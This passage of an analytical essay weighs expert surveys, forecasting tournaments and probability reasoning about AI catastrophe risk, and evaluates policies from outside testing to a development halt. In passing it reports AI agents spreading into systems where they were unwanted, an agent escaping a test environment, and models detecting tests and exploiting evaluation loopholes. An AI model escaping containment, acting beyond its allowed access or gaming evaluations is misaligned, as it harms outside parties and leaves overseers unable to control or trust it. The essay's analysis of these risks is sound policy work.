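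If the same thing happens with AI, someone who saves five hours a week with a chatbot may come to think AI is safer without learning anything about its safety. The incidents of 2026 probably had the opposite effect on some people, who may now underestimate how useful AI is.

People can also be too frightened of one outcome and too calm about another. Albergotti (2026) warns in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that blind belief in AI extinction can distract people from risks such as economic or social upheaval. Loewenstein and colleagues note that flood insurance is notoriously hard to sell, even with heavy subsidies, and suggest this is because floods evoke pale mental images. People may likewise worry too little about a slow and permanent loss of human power to AI, because they have no single terrible scene to imagine.

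A lack of emotion doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on patients whose brain damage blocked their normal emotional reactions but left their reasoning largely intact. These patients made much worse decisions about risk.

People should test calm the same way as fear. In the table's middle row, a researcher's calm lowers the probability of danger from 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only one researcher in ten would be calm if the danger were real. But suppose her salary, shares and enjoyment of the work would keep her calm with a probability of 0.4 whether or not the danger were real. Her calm would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of danger would stay at 5 per cent.

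## What expert opinion and probability estimates add

When a structural engineer declares a bridge unsafe, most people believe her without checking her calculations. She has studied how bridges fail, and bridges she condemned in the past turned out to be cracked. She inspected this one herself instead of repeating a colleague's opinion, and she isn't being paid by anyone who would profit from its closure. Her judgment would be weaker evidence if any of these things were missing.

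AI researchers who forecast catastrophe are in a weaker position, because nobody has ever seen people try to control a superintelligence. They may still know a lot about part of the forecast. In the earlier four-factor illustration, people who train AI models should be able to judge well how capable the models may become, and fairly well what aims they pick up. But containment also depends on computer security, and whether its failure leads to catastrophe depends on things like epidemics, armies and power grids.

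Marcus and Philip Ball object that expertise in AI doesn't include knowledge of wars, pathogens or extinction. This is a good objection to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, which covers all four factors, but not to his statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. The objection applies equally to AI researchers who say there is nothing to worry about.

One way around the problem is to ask specialists only about their own subject. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each rated the severity and likelihood of risks in their own field. They also chose the three areas of risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent chose them, and four other risks got more than 21 per cent each. Experts who agree that AI is dangerous may therefore be worried about quite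 different risks.

### What AI researchers answer in surveys

Since 2016 Katja Grace has led surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest, from 2024. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of those researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. He adds that most were academics with no company affiliation, and that 72 per cent wanted AI safety research given higher priority.

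The 2023 survey, which was nearly identical, shows how much such results depend on the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording. The 2024 result may therefore reflect a modest rise in concern or no rise at all. The researchers who answered in 2023 each received one of three versions at random:

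| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |

The second version is the closest to loss of control, but its median is higher than the first's, which is inconsistent. Failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted herself, and the habit of answering in round numbers may exaggerate the gap. But naming a cause seems to have made the outcome more believable, as it did for people who offered to pay more for flight insurance covering death from terrorism than for insurance covering death from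 any cause.

People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in its 2023 survey, and 15 per cent did. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit when extinction came up. The best check was the median among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which was also 5 per cent.

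That check is good evidence against the claim that worried people inflated the median. It also weakens the median as expert evidence, because some of these researchers couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject, and their skill at designing neural networks may not have given them much insight into it. Researchers who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an example of strong self-selection. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the first question, and their median before the event was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent. Other differences, such as the date, may have contributed to the gap, but the researchers' median of 5 per cent doesn't look like the result of surveying mainly people who took part because they were worried.

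Another problem is that estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts cites a study in which researchers first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than the usual ones. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who meant 0.0001 per cent would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. She is probably right about the AI researchers, but such a large effect from a change of format is a reason not to rely on anyone's exact figure.

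The 1,321 researchers who answered the first version in 2023 also disagreed widely, with answers ranging from 0 to 70 per cent even after leaving out the most extreme tenth. AI Impacts acknowledges that with a spread like this, individual answers must be fairly inaccurate on average, and that it isn't clear how much of the probability was for literal extinction. Grace suspects that little of it was.

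The surveys therefore give limited support to the September warnings. They show that more than a fringe of AI researchers take catastrophe seriously. But Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, whereas the first question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. A researcher who answered 10 per cent might give Hubinger's claim a much lower probability.

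*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer poll on policy, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can favour this without thinking that catastrophe is likely.

### Experts against practised forecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and subject experts together for a tournament on threats to humanity. They worked in teams for months, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median forecasts about AI:

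| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

Extinction here includes the population falling below 5,000. Hubinger's figure for 2036 is about nine times what the median AI expert in the tournament gave for 2050. But the tournament had only about 30 AI experts, and it ended before most of the progress that now worries people.

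Nobody can pay forecasters in 2100 for being right, so the institute rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks, and the top fifth of superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.088 per cent. This may not mean that better forecasters worry less, because superforecasters did better at the task mainly by predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Predicting what a group thinks is also different from predicting what will happen. According to the replies to Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched a later panel, the institute had to reword one of its results after critics noticed that the question had asked what panellists would say.

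A record of past forecasts would be a better guide to whom to trust, and 38 of the tournament's questions now have answers. AI won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The experts had given this a probability of only 8.6 per cent, but the superforecasters' estimate was even lower, at 2.3 per cent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, compared with 9.7 per cent for the superforecasters.

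All four results depended on how fast language models improved in general, so they weren't independent. Their combined likelihood ratio in favour of the experts is therefore much closer to the 2 to 4 that each gives alone than to the 65 or so that independent results would give. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same ranking of forecasters over the last 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

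This is a reason to prefer AI experts' forecasts about the speed of progress, but little reason to prefer their forecasts about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy and how much risk they saw.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the institute's newer panel from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. The median estimate for 2100 is 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. That fivefold difference is close to the factor of about 4.5 by which capability gains raised the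 total in the four-factor illustration. Even with rapid progress, the median is 1 per cent by 2030 and 5 per cent by 2050. Most of these deaths might not involve loss of control.

The panel finished before the attack on Hugging Face, so its members may worry more now. Even then, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. A general difference in optimism about AI therefore doesn't explain why the two groups' estimates of extinction differ.

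In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, work together for eight weeks to try to close the gap between their forecasts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so the remaining disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding.

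The sceptics and the worried group also agreed about capability. Both gave a probability of about 90 per cent that by 2100 AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work. They disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of severe harm to humanity from AI and the worried group 40 per cent, so a large part of their disagreement was about timing. A sceptic of this kind could see every benchmark result from 2026 and hardly change her estimate.

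A sceptic might change her estimate if she saw AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said evidence of such dangerous abilities would be one of the strongest reasons for them to reconsider. The Hugging Face agents only partly meet that condition, because they spread into systems where nobody wanted them but did little to avoid shutdown.

### Whether anyone can justify a number

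Some critics think all these figures are worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no past case is similar enough to extinction by AI.

The second way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and government.

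Forecasters who rely on personal judgement can support their estimates only with a good record on other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a rival without this habit. A forecaster's record might therefore never show that she said 1 per cent when the true probability was one in a million.

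The argument is right about tiny probabilities but weaker against a figure like Hubinger's. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of 50 unrelated events and none of them happens. If her estimates were right, the chance of that would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so people will notice that she exaggerates. A forecaster's record can show that her 10 per cent usually means something close to 10 per cent, but not that her skill carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point, arguing that nobody would believe a prediction of alien landings just because the person who made it was good at calling elections.

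Gold is more concerned with how the public interprets a probability estimate. Most people who read that Anthropic's head of alignment science puts the risk above 10 per cent will assume it is an expert estimate, but Gold notes that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than a decade of professional experience. Gold accepts that personal probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but he wants researchers to explain publicly how things could go wrong without giving a number.

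Without a number, though, readers may interpret the same warning very differently. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader may take that to mean 2 per cent and another 40. "Possible" is vaguer still. Readers can compare Hubinger's estimate with the tournament's 1.1 per cent, and anyone who finds his estimate too high can say by how much. He also presented it as his personal view, so Gold's complaint is a fairer criticism of the headlines than of him.

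Refusing to give a number doesn't remove the uncertainty. AI Impacts points out that policies rely on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. Grace regards the survey figures as rough estimates that need closer study, and doesn't recommend acting on the exact percentages.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even though a rumour can be good evidence. Strict rules of evidence let people with different priors eventually agree, but they are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about 80 years before scientists reached even a rough consensus. Cotra sympathizes with Narayanan and Kapoor's wish to keep speculation out of policy, although she strongly disagrees with them about the danger. They object only to using these forecasts in public policy, because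 they think governments must be able to explain their reasons.

When researchers give a probability, the most useful thing they can add is how they arrived at it, because the figure reflects their prior as well as the evidence they have seen. Hubinger might have reached his estimate by starting at 5 per cent and seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2, or by starting at 1 in 1,000 and seeing evidence with a ratio of 111. In the first case, his estimate is mostly his prior, and someone with a different prior needn't change their own estimate much. In the second, an outsider would have good reason to think he knew something important.

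### Ten alarms or one

The number of worried experts matters much less than how they came to be worried. Suppose someone starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability of catastrophic loss of control, and an expert's alarm is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Ten independent alarms have a combined likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability to just over 50 per cent. If nine of the experts are only repeating the tenth, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 0.2 per cent. If the ten got their opinions from three independent sources, the ratio is 8 and the probability rises to 0.8 per cent.

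AI models are an extreme example of agreement without independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the question put to the 1,321 researchers. The models' mean estimate was 10.2 per cent, and nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers should not count as 241 expert opinions, because the models learned from much the same writing, including the published surveys and extensive discussion of figures like 10 per cent.

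Many of the best-known researchers have taken part in the same discussions for years, though their views are not simply copies of one another. Alexander links to a 62-page debate from October 2013 between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017 Amodei described OpenAI's safety team as consisting of himself and Christiano. These records show that their fears are much older than Coxon's thread and so did not come from him. They also show that three of the most influential people to warn about AI were talking with each other, or with mutual contacts, long before the public paid attention.

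An estimate based on expert opinion should count the calm experts as well as the alarmed ones. Suppose six experts out of ten are alarmed, and each alarmed opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each calm one a ratio of one half. Together, the ten opinions have a ratio of 2⁶ ÷ 2⁴, or 4, which raises a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 0.4 per cent. Someone who heard only from the six would use a ratio of 64 and arrive at about 6 per cent. Zeteo's list of nine experts who warn that AI could kill everyone has the same defect, because it leaves out experts who disagree. Surveys avoid it by asking experts regardless of their views.

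Narayanan and Kapoor describe a form of dependence between experts' opinions that even a survey can't remove. People often go into AI because they believe it can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think its effects might be terrible. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in the smaller AI safety community, a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment. In the 2023 collaboration, both the worried group and the sceptics treated a change of mind among their own peers as highly informative, so neither side's members had reached their views entirely independently.

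### The charge that the warnings are marketing

According to Zeteo, Coxon wrote in his thread that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", but many people thought it was. Alexander distinguishes several versions of the charge. One is that companies are advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. Another is that they want to distract people from smaller harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is that they want regulation that only a few large companies could satisfy, which would shut out competitors.

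Alexander first replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Besides the 2024 survey, he cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 per cent. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The survey data support Alexander, because in 2023 researchers in industry and in universities both gave median estimates of at least 5 per cent.

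He also argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. In 2013 Amodei didn't work in technology. By 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he was worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

Several of the people who gave warnings also risked or lost money by acting on their concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably lost millions in shares by leaving Anthropic when he did. Coxon still has OpenAI shares that would gain value if his warning worked as advertising, which complicates the story slightly, but the forfeited shares are still hard to reconcile with a sales campaign.

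Alexander calls all the stories about corporate plots "clearly false", and the marketing theory does fail to explain why these people are afraid. But a company can sincerely fear its product and also benefit from saying so, and an executive can honestly believe in a rule that happens to hurt smaller rivals. Such benefits may affect which warnings a company publicizes, even if they didn't create the fear.

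The sacrifices are evidence of honesty, but the engineer's opinion of the bridge was worth having for other reasons too. Honest people can still have reasons to hold on to a belief. A commenter on the 2023 collaboration pointed out that if the worried group is right, its members are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses very little by admitting that the risk is 2 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. Researchers who stay at a company they consider dangerous have another reason, because believing that less careful rivals would otherwise win makes their own work seem necessary.

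## How much evidence is needed before acting

Most people who insure their homes against fire don't expect a fire. They buy insurance because they can afford the premium, while a fire would ruin them. Someone can likewise think that AI will probably stay under human control and still want governments to guard against losing that control. Even if the critics are right about what people should believe, their argument doesn't settle what people should do.

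### Rudner and the cost of a mistake

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner compared testing a drug for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with checking a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles for defects. A tester should want far more confidence before passing the drug, because a mistake about it could kill people.

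By this reasoning, a company needs stronger evidence to rely on its AI staying under control than to rely on its chatbot being polite. But a government that halts AI development to prevent loss of control also needs strong evidence of the danger, because a mistaken halt would waste a great deal.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that how bad an error would be matters to decisions and not to beliefs. Suppose a scientist is testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor giving it to children needs more confidence than a vet giving it to animals, but the probability that the batch is clean is the same for both. The scientist can tell them the probability and let each decide. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is, and again has to judge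 whether the evidence for it is good enough.

Rudner has a point about how carefully people should check an estimate before they publish it. But Jeffrey's division suits the AI dispute better, because how terrible human extinction would be doesn't affect how likely it is. High stakes can justify a precaution against something that people should still consider improbable.

### A threshold for acting

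A simple rule is to take a precaution when

probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost

with the loss and the cost in the same units. Suppose a measure costs 1 and halves the chance of a loss of 1,000. If the probability of the loss is 1 per cent, the average loss is 10 without the measure and 5 with it, so people save 5 by spending 1. They break even when the probability is 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5), or 0.2 per cent.

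At Hubinger's 10 per cent, the measure is worth 50 times its cost. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, which makes the measure worth 1.9 times its cost. It is therefore justified on either estimate, although they differ by a factor of 26. At the 0.088 per cent given by the tournament's top fifth of superforecasters, the measure would be worth less than it costs.

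The threshold is just as sensitive to the other quantities. In the table, the loss is always 1,000.

| Cost of the measure | Share of the risk removed | Worth it above a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 20 | 50% | 4% |
| 20 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 5% | Never |

Proving that catastrophe is 10 per cent likely is not enough to justify a particular measure, because the case also depends on how much of the risk the measure would remove. That may be the hardest quantity to estimate. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, pointed out that people can't tell what a measure achieves unless they know the risk without it. That risk is clear for an asteroid that will hit unless somebody diverts it. But AI companies already have commercial reasons to work on control, so it is hard to say what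 would happen without further action.

People can still use probabilities to compare a measure with what companies are doing now, so the reader goes too far in concluding that they are useless here. The comment does expose a weakness in figures like Hubinger's, which don't specify what precautions people will take. Amodei (2026) thinks the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern the technology, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he similarly rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster.

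### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the loss is large enough, the rule will justify any precaution against it at any probability above zero. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Whenever Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the offer, until he is promising a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the man can deliver at one in ten quadrillion. Multiplying that chance by the number of days promised gives an expected gain of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

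Someone could defend almost any restriction on AI by counting everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it means an expected loss of a million lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the reward is infinite. They think it strongly influences the AI safety community.

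Pascal's mugging is a good reason to distrust an argument that uses the size of the stakes to make up for a lack of evidence, but it does not justify ignoring a 1 per cent risk. People ordinarily insure against risks of that size. Tiny probabilities can also be cited on both sides. A halt to AI might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a discovery that would have saved humanity from something else, and multiplying that chance by the stakes would count against the halt.

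Counting only people now alive avoids astronomical numbers, but the result is still unreliable if the probabilities are. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. Someone who can't choose between these estimates might weight them equally and get an average of about 40 million deaths, nearly all of it from the higher estimate, which may be only a guess.

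### What extraordinary measures require

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore demand a strong justification from anyone who wants to restrict AI, for example by banning the release of models that anyone can download and modify. Many people and companies benefit from these models, and a government would have to persuade them to give up that benefit because of a speculative future danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden is on those who would limit other people's freedom, much as it is on those who make a surprising claim under the Sagan rule.

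Sunstein's work on the precautionary principle gives this demand its best theoretical support. The strong form of the principle is that people should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that this gives no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but delays drugs that would have saved lives, so the principle forbids both strict and lax testing. He thought that people find its advice clear only because they overlook some of the risks.

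Halting AI would carry risks of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a long delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Sunstein still defended a narrower principle that supports precautions against the worst risks, including some whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they bring.

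Money and attention spent on one danger are also unavailable for others. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues on these grounds that policymakers and researchers should devote most of their effort to more urgent harms from AI. This is a fair objection to expensive measures, but a weaker one to measures such as incident reporting, which would also help with urgent harms.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the existential risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk. Another reader asked how they could know this. If nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would add to it. The reader accepted their test for policies and proposed a second one, that policies should also help if the risk is high.

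### The evidence dilemma

The usual argument against waiting for proof is that proof may arrive too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report doesn't recommend a particular policy.

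The evidence can change quickly. In July 2025, the Brookings commentary stated that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician, and that there was still plenty of time to work on alignment. By November 2026, METR had found that AI was probably already speeding up research at Anthropic. Sixteen months is a short time to draft a law, pass it and hire the people to enforce it.

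Some of the evidence may never arrive. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

Whether it is worth waiting depends on what the measure costs. The earlier measure costs 1 and halves the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent, acting now saves 5 on average, for a net gain of 4. If people instead wait to pay until they have unmistakable evidence that the catastrophe is coming, they will usually pay nothing. Their average gain would be 4.99 if the evidence always came in time. Waiting is therefore better only if the evidence has more than about an 80 per cent chance of coming in time.

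For a measure that costs 4, acting now gains only 1, and waiting is better if the chance of a clear warning arriving in time is above about 20 per cent. So people can reasonably take cheap precautions on weak evidence and wait for a clearer warning before taking expensive ones. But they need to prepare the expensive ones beforehand, or the warning will be of little use.

### From outside testing to a halt

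Outside testing and incident reporting are the least burdensome of the main proposals. They take up staff time and may delay a release, but a government can drop them if they prove useless. They also produce the evidence that critics ask for. Such measures could be worthwhile even if permanent loss of control would never happen, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed an outside company though they were far from superintelligent.

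In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee, and compared them with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In his November essay, he proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and independent testing at every leading AI company.

Testing reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, under a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

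Limits on the pace of development have greater downsides, because companies give up progress and everyone else waits longer for the benefits. In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a slowdown because he thought studying the models of the day to make later ones safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk. To help slow development, he proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.

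Lifland's group estimates from a model that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay AI able to automate nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as an experiment. Under the same model, that version would add a delay of about four weeks if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. His estimates are medians from wide ranges, and he thinks this one is slightly too low. Even so, a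 measure that sets a company back considerably may remove very little risk.

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on capability itself in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and Altman and Brockman write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

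One proposal for limiting AI capabilities would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The score reflects capability, not propensity, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how readily they would switch off a monitor. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without these details, nobody can estimate how much risk the limits would remove or what their downsides would be.

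A complete halt would have the greatest downsides, though its supporters consider them small compared with the danger. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. Suppose a one-year halt delays medical advances that would have saved 10 million lives, and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. If the halt removed half of the risk, it would save more lives than the delay lost as long as the probability of catastrophe was above 0.25 per cent. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the probability would have to exceed 12.5 per cent. Grace's claim therefore depends on what researchers would achieve during the halt as well as on how likely catastrophe is.

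Grace also thinks a halt would be easy to end, because people would still want what AI can offer. But restrictions can last a long time. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban stood for more than half a century. The commercial pressure to resume AI development would be far greater, however, and no later government could undo an extinction or a permanent loss of human power. This is a good reason to accept some extra losses for a measure that keeps options open, although the deaths of people waiting for a cure would also be irreversible.

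Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland also considers competition with China, but he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

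A company that pauses alone could limit its losses by making the pause conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a plan in which a company stops its capability research, moves those staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. He acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

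Rivals would also need a way to verify that everyone had slowed down. According to Scientific American, Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown or pause, with agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The six-week delay is some evidence against that view, but not much if Lifland's estimate is right.

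Embedded evaluators could check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down, and Amodei regards embedding them as the key step in verification. A government that might want a halt in two years therefore has a reason to embed evaluators now, even if it thinks it will probably never need a halt.
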